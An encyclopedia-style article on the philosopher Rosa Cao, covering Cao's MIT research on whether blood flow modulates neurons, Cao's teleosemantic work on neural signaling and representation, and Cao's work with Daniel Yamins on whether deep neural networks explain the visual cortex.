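# Rosa Cao: from neuroscience at MIT to philosophy of mind at Stanford

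## How did Rosa Cao move from brain research at MIT to philosophy at Stanford?

Rosa Cao is a philosopher of neuroscience and cognitive science who first trained as a laboratory neuroscientist. Cao holds two doctorates, one in systems neuroscience from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2011) and one in philosophy from New York University (2018). Stanford University lists Cao as an associate professor of philosophy, a member of its Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, and an affiliate of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and its Symbolic Systems Program. Cao has written about what it takes for a signal in the brain to represent something, whether a mind depends on the material it is made of, and, with the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, how artificial neural networks can explain brains. Cao now studies agency in simple organisms and artificial systems.

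Cao earned a bachelor's degree in physics and biology at the University of Chicago in 2003. They then went to MIT, where they wrote a doctoral thesis, *The Hemo-Neural Hypothesis* (2011), under the neuroscientist Christopher Moore. The thesis was about whether the brain's blood supply does anything besides nourish the brain, which few neuroscientists considered an open question.

### The hemo-neural hypothesis

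Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second. An input that depolarizes a neuron makes the voltage across its membrane less negative, which brings it closer to firing, while an input that hyperpolarizes it does the opposite. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Astrocytes are non-neuronal cells that sit among the neurons and touch both synapses and blood vessels.

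When neurons in one spot become active, the small arteries nearby widen and blood rushes in, which neuroscientists call functional hyperemia. It underlies the signal in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood, not the firing itself. On the usual view, the blood only brings oxygen and sugar to the cells. Moore told MIT Technology Review that this "old-school view" treats blood as "the pizza delivery man". According to the magazine's article *Rethinking Thought*, he began to doubt it as a graduate student in the 1990s, while teaching doctors about fMRI, because the volume of blood looked far too large for the job.

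Moore and Cao proposed an alternative, the hemo-neural hypothesis, in the *Journal of Neurophysiology* in 2008, and Cao reprinted the paper as a chapter of her thesis. They hypothesized that changes in blood flow also modulate neural activity. On this view, arriving blood may alter how readily neurons fire, but it does not start them firing.

Moore and Cao's argument starts from Peter Fox and Marcus Raichle's 1986 finding that active brain tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses. Most researchers now estimate the excess at several times the need. The extra flow is also precisely targeted. In the part of the cortex that handles touch, it peaks within a single column of neurons about 400 microns across and can begin less than 200 milliseconds after the neurons respond. Other researchers had explained the excess as cooling or waste removal. Moore and Cao did not rule out these explanations,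 and they pointed out that blood could affect neurons even if supply matched demand exactly. The mismatch gave them a reason to look for a further function but did not show that one existed.

Moore and Cao borrowed an idea from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence to loosen their readers' assumptions. They described the brain's blood vessels without naming them, as a fine network whose density varies with the layers and columns of the cortex, whose activity shifts with perception and attention, and whose local failure causes predictable deficits. They then asked whether a scientist would guess that this system takes part in processing information, though they conceded that the anatomy does not compel this conclusion. The description is more a rhetorical device than evidence, since much of it would fit anything that reliably served active neurons.

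What the hypothesis needs is a mechanism. Several of the candidates act on neurons directly:

- Blood carries nitric oxide, a gas that passes into the surrounding tissue, and vessel walls may release more of it when flow rises. In the visual cortex, extra nitric oxide increases the firing of some neurons and reduces that of others.
- A widening vessel pushes on its surroundings. Arteries on the brain's surface can expand by 30 to 40 percent during stimulation of the sensory nerves, and many neurons have ion channels that open when their membrane stretches. Some of these channels would excite the cell and others would quiet it.
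- Blood largely sets the temperature of the brain, and small changes in temperature matter to neurons. Cooling one class of cortical neuron from 35 to 33 degrees Celsius halves the rate of the small spontaneous inputs it receives. This was the thinnest of the proposals, because nobody had measured how much functional hyperemia warms or cools a single column.

The indirect route runs through astrocytes. Their endfeet, the extensions that wrap blood vessels, carry channels sensitive to deformation. Their other branches surround synapses, and one astrocyte may contact thousands of neurons. When calcium rises inside an astrocyte, the cell can release glutamate and other substances that excite or suppress its neighbors. A widening vessel might therefore press on an endfoot and raise calcium there, which would spread through the cell and lead it to act on synapses. By 2008 other laboratories had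 good evidence that astrocytes act on synapses, but not that a widening vessel raises calcium in their endfeet. Moore and Cao expected direct effects within milliseconds to seconds, and effects through astrocytes only after seconds to tens of seconds, because calcium waves travel at a few microns per second.

Moore and Cao predicted that this would change the gain of local cortical circuits, meaning how strongly a circuit responds to a given input. A faint touch activates a wide patch of cortex at high gain, which helps an animal notice it, while the narrower response at low gain helps the animal tell one touch from another. A rat exploring with its whiskers sweeps them back and forth 5 to 12 times a second, sometimes for seconds before it meets anything. Moore and Cao thought the sweeping alone should raise blood flow in the whisker area of the cortex within about 250 milliseconds, so the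 extra blood would already have changed the state of the cortex when the whiskers touched an object.

They allowed that blood flow might raise or lower gain, depending on the brain area and the context. This is biologically reasonable, given how many mechanisms are involved, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a change in either direction supports it and only a clean null result would be evidence against it. They did predict a direction in one case, suggesting that a fall in blood flow could make neural tissue more excitable, which would be relevant to stroke and perhaps to epilepsy.

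### The experiments at MIT

To test any of this, an experimenter has to change blood flow without acting on the neurons, and almost every drug that widens or narrows blood vessels also affects neurons or astrocytes. Cao found an exception, pinacidil, which opens a potassium channel in the muscle around blood vessels, relaxing the muscle and widening the vessel. Neurons and glia (astrocytes and their relatives) have a different version of the channel, and pinacidil's affinity for it is roughly 100,000 times lower.

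Cao, Higashikubo and colleagues (2009), in *Pinacidil induces vascular dilation and hyperemia in vivo*, tested pinacidil first in living animals. They opened a small window in the skull over the touch cortex, applied the drug, and filmed the brain's surface under green light. In four anesthetized rats, the main artery began to widen within ten seconds and was widest after 50 to 60 seconds. In two awake mice, the artery widened by about 20 percent. The ethanol they had dissolved the drug in did not widen vessels on its own.

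They then bathed thin slices of rat cortex in the same drug while recording from single cells. A vessel in a slice has no blood pressure to push it open, and the 14 vessels they watched did not change significantly in width. Any change in the cells would therefore have to come from the drug itself. They saw none in 30 pyramidal neurons (the main excitatory cells of the cortex) or in 3 inhibitory neurons, and no significant effect in 35 astrocytes.

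Pinacidil is useful because it widens blood vessels without directly changing how neurons behave. So if a neuron in a living brain changes its behavior after a dose, the widened vessels are the likely cause. However, the drug cannot narrow vessels, is difficult to confine to a few of them, and works best on the first dose in each animal. At twice the usual concentration, two of eight pyramidal neurons also depolarized and lost the ability to spike.

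In the slice recordings, Cao unexpectedly found that all ten astrocytes tested changed voltage when the flow of fluid across the slice changed, several by as much as 10 millivolts. Cao could control the flow only crudely, and changing it may have altered temperature and oxygen as well as pressure, so the cause remains unclear. Still, the result suggested that brain cells respond to the kinds of physical conditions that blood flow affects.

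Cao then applied pressure to vessels directly. In slices from young rats, Cao inserted a fine quartz pipette into a surface vessel more than 300 microns from the cell being recorded and injected saline by hand, which widened the vessel by 20 to 40 percent. All five astrocytes depolarized, and eight of 16 neurons responded, most of them with spikes. Cao acknowledged that the pressure pulses could be violent, that slower ones worked much less reliably, and that the recordings could not distinguish neurons that responded directly to the pressure from neurons that responded to astrocytes.

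The central experiment of the thesis used living mice. Cao loaded the cortex with a dye that brightens as calcium rises and another that marks astrocytes, applied pinacidil, and watched with a two-photon microscope, which uses a laser to image cells below the surface. Cao tracked 220 regions in four mice, each an astrocyte's cell body or one of its endfeet. The calcium signal rose in 79 percent of regions while the vessels widened and in 65 percent while the vessels narrowed again. The rise came earlier at the endfeet than in the cell bodies, as expected if the vessel causes it. Twice in 89 runs, a wave of calcium started at the endfeet and traveled away from the vessel.

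A gap of 79 to 65 is modest, and the order of the runs could explain some of it, because the widening run always came first. Cao therefore repeated the experiment in five more mice, with the control runs before the pinacidil, and the effect disappeared. The calcium signal rose fastest in the control runs.

The equipment caused at least part of the trouble. Cao had been subtracting the brightness of the marker dye from the calcium signal to cancel out movement. In a third set of experiments, Cao found that the laser's power was drifting, doubling over an hour in some sessions, and that the marker dye was fading. Subtracting a fading marker makes calcium appear to rise. With a different solvent and an adjusted correction, 63 percent of regions in two further mice brightened while vessels widened, against 52 percent in the control runs and 56 percent during recovery. Very large increases appeared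 in 14 regions during widening and in none at other times. These results are suggestive, but they come from two animals and depend on a correction that Cao worked out after discovering the artifact. The thesis abstract reports only the positive result, and the full account is in the chapter.

Cao also searched the same recordings second by second for stretches in which small fluctuations in endfoot calcium and vessel width tracked each other, and found 189 in 44 runs. In the most common pattern, seen in 70 stretches, calcium rose just before the vessel narrowed or fell just before it widened. Cao concluded that influence seemed to run from vessel to astrocyte as often as the other way, but claimed only correlation. Calcium changed first in 108 stretches and the vessel in 81, which slightly favors the familiar direction, from astrocyte to vessel.

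The hypothesis is about neurons. In an appendix, Cao described imaging more than a thousand cells in 19 animals while vessels widened. Most showed no obvious effect. The one example shown was a neuron whose responses to whisker movement changed as the vessel widened. About 2 percent of the cells behaved this way, while others changed in the opposite direction or in no clear pattern. The thesis gave some support to the claim that vessels affect astrocytes, but the effect on sensory processing was still a prediction when Cao left the laboratory.

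### Later evidence

Cao had ended the thesis by hoping for a method to control the muscle of blood vessels with light, a technique called optogenetics. Moore was already trying to develop one with Edward Boyden of the MIT Media Lab when MIT Technology Review visited in 2008. Such methods now exist. *3D optogenetic control of arteriole diameter in vivo*, for example, describes one that narrows arterioles, the smallest arteries, in living mice with brief pulses of light.

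The most direct recent test, *Neurovascular coupling in the basolateral amygdala modulates negative emotions* (Ruan, Quan and colleagues, 2026), used this approach in a region involved in fear and stress that the 2008 paper hardly considered. The researchers bred mice whose arteriole muscle contracts under light and ran an optic fiber into the basolateral amygdala. The light reduced local blood volume by only about 3 percent, but after 15 minutes in the safety of their home cages the mice had more active neurons in the amygdala, higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, and more droppings, which the team had validated as a measure of stress. The researchers found no obvious rise in a protein that marks oxygen shortage.

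They found a similar result in mice genetically altered to lack a particular receptor in their vessel muscle. These mice had weaker functional hyperemia and overreacted to the mild stress of an open arena. Injecting only the amygdala with a drug that helps vessels widen brought their reactions back to normal.

The direction of the effect fits what Moore and Cao had proposed for stroke, that tissue becomes more excitable when it gets less blood. But Ruan and colleagues measured neural activity in the light experiments through c-Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons over tens of minutes, so their data cannot show second-by-second changes in gain. A test for oxygen shortage might also miss a mild shortage of fuel. Ruan and colleagues also weakened functional hyperemia in the whisker cortex, and the animals' stress responses did not change. This shows that the amygdala matters for stress,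 but they did not test whether the mice felt their whiskers differently, so the effect on touch remains unknown.

Evidence from the sensory cortex itself is less encouraging. *Nitric oxide is not responsible for initial sensory-induced neurovascular coupling response* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers used light to activate a class of inhibitory neurons in the whisker cortex of lightly anesthetized mice for two seconds. Blood flow rose strongly, but the combined spiking of cells around the electrode did not measurably change. Some change should have appeared if extra blood reliably altered ongoing activity there. The result is not decisive, because it comes from four mice, the study had another purpose, and combined spiking could hide some neurons speeding up while others slowed down, a pattern Moore and Cao explicitly allowed for. Extra blood could also change the response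 to touch without changing background activity.

The evidence for the mechanical route is better, at least in the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. Jammal Salameh and colleagues recorded electrical rhythms there that followed the pulse of blood pressure, as described in the commentary *Brain Regulates Neuronal Activity Directly through the Heartbeat*. The rhythms almost vanished when the team cut off the tissue's oxygen, so they came from neurons and not from an artery moving the electrode. *Mouse olfactory system acts as anemo-detector and anemo-discriminator*, a 2025 study of how mice sense airflow, adds evidence that some of the bulb's output neurons carry pressure-sensitive channels. Here a vessel acts on a neuron without an astrocyte in between, much as the 2008 paper suggested. However, the pulse arrives with every heartbeat whether or not the local neurons are active,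 whereas Moore and Cao proposed a role for the extra blood that neural activity draws in.

The evidence in people is indirect. *Vasculo-Neuronal Coupling and Neurovascular Coupling at the Neurovascular Unit*, a 2020 review, cites a study in which volunteers' brains responded less strongly to sights and sounds when they breathed air with 5 percent carbon dioxide, which widens blood vessels. Carbon dioxide has other effects on the brain, so the wider vessels may not have caused the weaker responses. *Spatial and temporal patterns of nitric oxide diffusion and degradation*, a modeling paper from the same year, describes the hypothesis as having "no definitive candidate mechanism".

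The evidence that blood vessels can influence neurons is therefore much stronger than it was in 2008. But none of these studies directly tests the more specific claim about functional hyperemia and the gain of the sensory cortex, so the evidence for that claim is no stronger.

### The turn to philosophy

The last chapter of Cao's thesis already made a philosophical argument. Cao suggested that as a biological system grows more complicated, new functions are added to existing machinery, so neurons probably process information with some of the same machinery they use for something as basic as metabolism. Showing this, Cao wrote, would favor "a more intensely biological view of brain function" over the picture of the brain as a computer that merely happens to be alive. Cao called this layering of functions generative entrenchment, a term from the Chicago philosopher of biology William Wimsatt.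 In the acknowledgments, Cao thanked Wimsatt and three other philosophers, Peter Godfrey-Smith, Sean Kelly and Daniel Dennett, for reminders of why neuroscience is exciting.

Cao went on to work with two of them, first as a postdoctoral fellow with Dennett at the Tufts Center for Cognitive Studies and then on a National Science Foundation fellowship with Kelly at Harvard. A later article, *Crowding out Memetic Explanation* (2020), is about memes, units of culture that Dennett had long argued spread and evolve somewhat as genes do. Cao wrote their second doctorate at New York University under the philosopher of mind Ned Block.

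The dates of Cao's posts around that doctorate are unclear. The biography in WashU's *Colloquium* announcement, for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, lists fellowships at Tufts and then Harvard, followed by an assistant professorship in philosophy and cognitive science at Indiana University, all before Stanford. It gives no years, so the fellowships may have come before the NYU doctorate or overlapped with it. Cao's first philosophy article, on information in the brain, appeared in 2012, so Cao was already changing fields within about a year of the MIT degree. Cao had moved to Stanford by August 2019, the date of Open Philanthropy's *Professor Rosa Cao, Assistant Professor of Philosophy* (2019), a notice of a conversation with Cao about computational models of the brain's biophysics.

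Cao's Stanford courses for 2025–26 include the philosophy of neuroscience, the philosophy of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and a seminar on games and play. Cao is the dissertation advisor of one doctoral student, Mariel Goddu, and a reader for three others.

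## When does a signal in the brain represent something?

Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge at a particular angle comes into view, and neuroscientists commonly say that these neurons represent the edge. A representation, as philosophers use the term, is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly, much as a map can show a street in the right or wrong place. Its content is how the world has to be for it to be correct. If the firing merely correlates with edges, an observer can infer an edge from it, as they can infer fire from smoke, but the correlation doesn't make the firing correct or incorrect. The firing could also correlate with edges even if no other part of the brain used it.

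Correlation also doesn't settle what a brain state is about. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, consider a person watching a red object move. One state in the person's visual system responds to the motion, another to the color, and both feed a later state that combines them. The later state correlates with the moving red object, but it correlates at least as well with the motion state that helps cause it. A theory based only on correlations therefore cannot determine whether the later state represents the object or the motion state.

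Neuroscientists look for more than correlation. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces. Researchers have asked whether its activity carries information about faces, whether anything besides faces changes it, whether it stays the same when the lighting or position of a face changes, and whether the rest of the brain uses it. Cao's papers on representation are mostly about what has to use a signal, and how, before the signal means anything.

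### Senders and receivers

Cao works within teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by the biological functions of signals and of the systems that use them. A function is roughly an effect that helped a trait survive natural selection. Cao combines this with a model of communication that Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, trace to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The sender sees the army but can only hang lanterns, and the receiver has to choose how to act from the lanterns alone. A single lantern means "by land" only because of the habits of the people at each end. Lewis assumed that both sides chose their habits rationally. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice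 with natural selection or simple learning, which allowed theorists to apply the model to animals and cells.

In *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012), Cao asked whether neurons fit this model, and argued that a signal carries genuine semantic information only if its receiver is competent and has some flexibility in how it responds. A competent receiver can use the signal to get rewards from its environment. A monkey that hears an alarm call meets both conditions, because climbing a tree may save its life and it could have done something else, whereas a domino that falls when its neighbor hits it meets neither.

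A single neuron is more like the domino than neuroscientists' usual descriptions suggest. It receives chemical signals from its neighbors and either fires or does not. An experimenter can compare the firing with the picture on a screen, but the next neuron receives only the firing. Cao concluded that signaling between single neurons is "only weakly semantic at best". Neurons' activity carries plenty of correlational information about the outside world, but the neurons have little or no access to what that information means. Representing the world requires the whole organism as the receiver, and any particular set of neurons contributes only a little to that.

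The most serious challenge to this conclusion is that it requires too much of a signal before counting it as a representation. Pohl and colleagues require only that a neural response make information available to other processes in the brain. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, Shea (2024) also assigns contents to states inside an animal. He imagines a finch with one internal state that responds to other finches, another that responds to nest sites, and a third that triggers an attack when the other two occur together. On his theory, each state has its own content because each helps explain how attacking won nest sites for the bird's ancestors.

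Shea and Cao disagree less than it first appears. On Shea's account, too, what an internal state represents depends on what the whole bird achieves, and that state need not be a single neuron. They still disagree about whether the organism's success determines what its parts represent. Cao's 2012 argument makes this doubtful for individual neurons, but it is less convincing for large populations of neurons, whose activity can guide many different actions.

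The argument also depends on the assumption that neurons are the right parts to examine. In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao pointed out that if the brain's function is to process signals, then its functional units are whatever sends and receives them. Neurons are the default candidates, with spikes as their signals, but Cao thought synapses fit this description better. Astrocytes, which Cao had studied at MIT, might count as signaling too. Cao also asked whether signaling would remain the best model of brain function once neuroscientists looked beyond neurons.

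### Informational and functional content

The 2012 paper was about which receivers are good enough for a signal to have meaning. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2017), Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao turned to how to work out what a given signal means, and distinguished two kinds of content.

A signal's informational content is the list of how likely each state of the world is given the signal, provided that the signal changes at least one of those probabilities. It depends on how common the states are and on when the sender signals, not on what the receiver does.

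Functional content depends on success. A signal has it only if evolution, learning or another selection process keeps the sender and receiver at an equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its strategy alone. The receiver must also respond to this signal differently from at least one other. For Shea and colleagues, the content consists of the states of the world in which the sender uses the signal and both sides do better than a baseline. The baseline is the average payoff each would get if the receiver ignored all signals and followed its best fixed policy. Each state's weight depends on how likely it is given the signal and how far the payoffs exceed the baseline, using the smaller gain if the two sides' gains differ.

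In an invented example, a meerkat lookout watches the sky while a companion feeds. Half the birds that pass are eagles and half are harmless storks. The lookout calls at every eagle, but its eyesight is imperfect, so it also calls at half the storks. Out of 100 birds, it calls at 50 eagles and 25 storks, so a call raises the probability of an eagle from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers that of a stork from 1/2 to 1/3. Skyrms measures each change as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, for the eagle and about −0.58 bits for the stork. In the notation of Shea and colleagues, the informational content of the call is <2/3, 1/3>. This content rules out neither bird, so a call at a stork is not false.

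Now suppose that both animals earn one point when the companion hides from an eagle or keeps feeding under a stork, and zero otherwise. If the companion ignored the calls, it would be right half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. If it hides at every call, it is right about all 50 eagles and the 25 storks that drew no call, an average of 0.75. Hiding at a call earns 1 when there is an eagle and 0 when there is a stork, so only the payoff from eagles keeps the two animals using the call. Its functional content is <1, 0>, which means "eagle", and a call at a stork is false. If the companion ran into the open at every call, the informational content would be the same, but the call would have no functional content, because nothing would keep the animals using it.

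Shea and colleagues use this to explain deception. In one of their cases, high-quality males always send a costly mating signal, low-quality males send it a third of the time, and females accept half the males that send it. The signal leaves the two kinds of male equally likely, so it rules nothing out. But both sexes do better than their baseline only when the male is high-quality, so the signal's functional content is that he is high-quality. The signal is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her. Theorists who study such models already described these males as lying, but probabilities alone could not justify that description.

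The definition has odd results in other cases. In one, a sender has only two signals for three states and uses one signal for two of them. The receiver's response to that signal earns 7 in one of these states and 4 in the other. With equally likely states the baseline is also 4, so the signal's content includes only the state that earns 7. The definition therefore seems to make the signal false whenever the sender uses it in the other state, even though nobody is deceiving anyone and two signals allow no better arrangement. If that state earned slightly more than 4, the signal would be true there. Shea and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but they acknowledge a related problem. In some games with costly signals, both sides end up worse off than they would be without signaling, and the definition then gives their signals no content. They suggest a more local baseline but do not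 settle the question.

Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, had offered another way to allow for false signals. He takes a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which the sender uses a different signal for each state. The meerkat's call also means "eagle" on this account. It avoids payoff baselines, but makes a signal's content depend on a situation that may never occur.

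A broader objection applies to any theory that bases content on natural selection. According to Shea, Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that past benefits rarely explain why a trait exists at the frequency it does. Aggressive finches win nests from passive ones but do very badly against each other, so their numbers depend on the mix of the two types and not just on the benefit of winning nests. Shea replies that a theory of content needs only the occasions on which the behavior helped and the conditions that made it help, not the whole evolutionary history. He notes that he, Godfrey-Smith and Cao designed functional content for such mixed populations. His reply works as a defense of how the theory assigns contents, but he also concedes that content only partly summarizes why a signal exists.

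### Neural codes and predictive processing

Neuroscientists often describe the brain as using a code, in which patterns of spikes stand for features of the world. In 2019 the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued that coding is a poor metaphor for what brains do. Cao and a coauthor replied that his arguments work against "immodest" codes, which scientists attribute to the signals they study, but do not rule out "modest" codes, which neurons themselves may learn. But according to the abstract on Cao's Stanford University page, modest codes probably bring "only modest explanatory gains". This fits the 2012 argument, since a code that a neuron can use may have little to do with edges or faces. The issue matters for computational explanations, the subject of a chapter Cao published in 2019, because a scientist who says that a brain computes something has to say which activity stands for which quantity.

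Cao made a more pointed version of this argument in *New Labels for Old Ideas* (2020), about predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In this theory, signals traveling down from higher areas carry the predictions, and signals going up carry only the errors. On the traditional view, upward signals carry information about the stimulus, and downward signals adjust how the brain processes it.

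Cao argued that, as accounts of perception, the two theories can describe the same system. Suppose a cell receives an input of 10 from below and an inhibitory input of 7 from above, and passes on 3. A predictive theorist calls the 7 a prediction and the 3 an error, while a traditional theorist calls the 7 context and the 3 the new information in the stimulus. Both describe the same wiring and numbers, so we can't tell which theory is right by recording from the cell. That would take a principled way to assign contents to the signals, and Cao found that predictive theorists had not provided one.

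Cao allowed that predictive processing could make a different, testable claim, that spikes from higher brain areas physically cancel spikes from lower ones, much as noise-cancelling headphones cancel sound. That claim would be about the brain's machinery rather than what its signals mean. Cao also questioned the argument that sending only errors saves effort. If a value can range from 0 to 100, the error in predicting it can range from −100 to 100, so errors take less effort to send only if they are usually small.

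A reviewer of the paper objected that the two theories might lead to different systems, because a network without downward predictions would probably learn different connections. Cao accepted that this was plausible but replied that the argument concerned moment-to-moment perception, after learning has set the connections. The reply is fair, but it limits the conclusion, because much of the appeal of predictive processing is that it would explain perception, learning and action together. Cao set action aside and thought that prediction errors have a distinctive role in learning. A defender of predictive processing could also use teleosemantics to assign the missing contents, by asking which interpretation of a signal explains the success of whatever uses it.

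### What representations are for

By 2022 Cao was asking a more practical question. In slides for a workshop in Dublin, *What are representations for?* (2022), Cao separated four things that researchers mean by the word:

- A person's thoughts and experiences, which the person can introspect. Neuroscience is supposed to explain these.
- A pattern of neural activity that varies with something of interest. Here the word is mainly a short name for a complicated physical event.
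- Anything that plays a certain functional role, such as standing for something or carrying information for a user. This might connect facts about wiring to facts about behavior.
- A scheme that maps a range of contents onto a range of physical states, as a computer format does.

Cao then showed a textbook passage about vision and labeled its uses of "representation", which shifted between these meanings within a few sentences. Her slides also quote the neuroscientist Florian Engert, who describes the brain as turning one set of spikes into another. If a purely physical description like his is possible, the word "representation" has to add something to it.

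When a frog catches a fly, a long chain of causes runs from the fly through the frog's eye and brain to its tongue. According to Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers, Cao's article *Putting Representations to Use* (2022) emphasizes that describing a state in the frog's brain as representing the fly picks out the part of this chain that matters for explaining the catch. Egan takes this to support her view that scientists attribute content for practical reasons. Richmond goes further in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, arguing that philosophers should ask what representational notions enable scientists to do instead of what representation is.

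The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects that representation in people must involve more than this. He argues that patients with Alzheimer's disease lose real abilities to think about the world, and that a theory has to explain what they have lost. Cao agreed with him that mental representations exist, but they disagree about whether neuroscientists who study something else may also use the word "representation".

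In 2023 Cao published an article on the popular view that mental representations "stand in for" things, as a model does. Cao's Dublin slides help show what this could mean by contrasting a simple detector with what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks something in the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behavior. A reflex that makes an insect run from a puff of air needs only a detector. An animal that knows where water is can use that knowledge to drink, avoid rivals or find its way home.

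Many philosophers think maps and models are the clearest cases of representation, because their parts are arranged like the parts of what they depict. Artiga (2026) examines a strong version of this view, which holds that using such a correspondence makes a representation different in kind from a detector. Krakauer accepts that some neural structures may mirror the world but denies that they will explain human thought.

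### The survey of scientists

Favela and Machery tested how researchers use the word "represent" in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analyzed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of things such as faces. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

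A very large majority of respondents agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged the particular cases, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the pictures. Their answers clustered in the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed groups. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them.

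Favela and Machery also varied the details:

- It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- Psychologists were somewhat readier to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces and not also to houses. For neuroscientists the effect was too small to be clear.
- Telling participants that the area belonged to a wider network for recognizing faces had no detectable effect on their use of "represents".
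- When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant.

Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is unclear and confused, and suggested that scientists might reform or drop it. They later gave more weight to a third possibility, that its vagueness helps researchers in different fields communicate.

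The descriptions left out much of what Cao's theory requires. They did not include an animal using the brain activity to get something it needed, so a middling answer may have been the right one. The wider network gave the area a role in a larger system, but the descriptions did not include a history of selection for that role. A single response to a house could also be noise rather than an error. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, found it odd to treat wide use of the word "representation" as a shared doctrine when nobody knew what its users were committed to. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, answered that this was their point, since researchers consider representations important without really knowing what the word means.

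Cao responded to the survey in a 2025 commentary, *Assessing the Landscape of Representational Concepts*. In his published discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks summarized the commentary as arguing that scientists may use the word confidently in several ways that the survey did not capture. Cao added in the discussion that neuroscience is fragmented and that its subcultures should be free to keep their own uses. Cao said the harm comes from sliding between neural and mental representation and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't", and gave the example of philosophers who read that the brain contains neural representations and assume that science has vindicated talk of thoughts.

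Krakauer replied that one word with two such different meanings will always cause this confusion, and that his students already complain about it. Cao granted that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice but saw nothing wrong in principle with using the word in different ways. Edouard Machery argued that even when scientists mean very little by "representation", using the word leads them to favor some kinds of model over others, a problem that careful definitions may not solve.

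Cao suspected that usage varies by subfield, which would support the case for several legitimate meanings. Favela and Machery had hoped to compare subfields but had too few participants.

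## Can artificial neural networks explain how the brain works?

Researchers can compare an artificial network with a brain without first deciding what either one represents. They show both the same pictures and check whether activity in the network predicts activity in the brain. Daniel Yamins, who works in psychology and computer science at Stanford, and his colleagues published a pioneering comparison of this kind in 2014. Cao and Yamins later asked whether a network that predicts brain activity also explains it.

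A deep neural network is a computer model made of many layers of simple connected units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and then applies a nonlinear rule, such as outputting zero when the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the objects in photographs.

The brain system in question is the ventral visual pathway, which supports object recognition. It runs through areas V1, V2 and V4, in that order, to inferior temporal cortex (IT). A V1 neuron responds to edges in a small part of the scene. IT neurons respond to much larger parts, and scientists can read an object's category, position and size from their activity.

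Critics accept that networks predict activity in these areas but deny that they explain it. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe the complaint that nobody understands the networks either, so scientists end up explaining one mystery with another. Another complaint is that researchers have to fit the network's activity to the brain data before comparing them, which looks like mere curve-fitting. Cao and Yamins answered both complaints in two papers, which they posted as preprints in 2021 and published in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2024.

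### The 3M++ criteria

In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins started from model-to-mechanism mapping (3M), a criterion that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organization of the mechanism behind it, and the mathematical relations among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. Artificial neural networks seem to fail this test because their units don't emit spikes, and most neuroscientists doubt that brains learn the way these networks do.

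Cao and Yamins replied that neuroscientists leave out details too. Someone who records only firing rates assumes that the exact timing of each spike doesn't matter for the behavior in question. It is hard to know how much a model can leave out, and their expanded criteria, 3M++, add two requirements that limit these omissions.

The model has to run, which means it must take the same kind of input as the brain, including new inputs, and produce the behavior that scientists want to explain. A diagram with one box for V1 and another for IT doesn't qualify, because nobody can give it a photograph and get back the name of an object. Testing on new inputs also excludes models that only summarize existing data.

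The model must also map to a brain by the same kind of transform that maps one animal's brain to another's. No two monkeys have matching sets of neurons, so even an excellent model could not match every monkey neuron for neuron. For the higher visual areas, Cao and Yamins provisionally use a linear transform:

nᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ mⱼ(x)

Here nᵢ(x) is the firing rate of neuron i when the animal sees image x, and mⱼ(x) is the activity of unit j in one layer of the network. The fixed weight aⱼᵢ sets how much unit j contributes to the prediction for neuron i, and the sum runs over all units in the layer. If only two units have nonzero weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and their activities for an image are 10 and 20, the predicted rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 9. Researchers estimate the weights from some images and test the predictions on others. To compare two monkeys, they use the same formula with the second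 monkey's neurons in place of the network's units.

This is the reply to the charge of curve-fitting. If fitting weights is a legitimate way to compare two monkeys, it is also a legitimate way to compare a monkey and a network. The comparison between monkeys also gives a fair target, since a model only has to predict a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's brain does.

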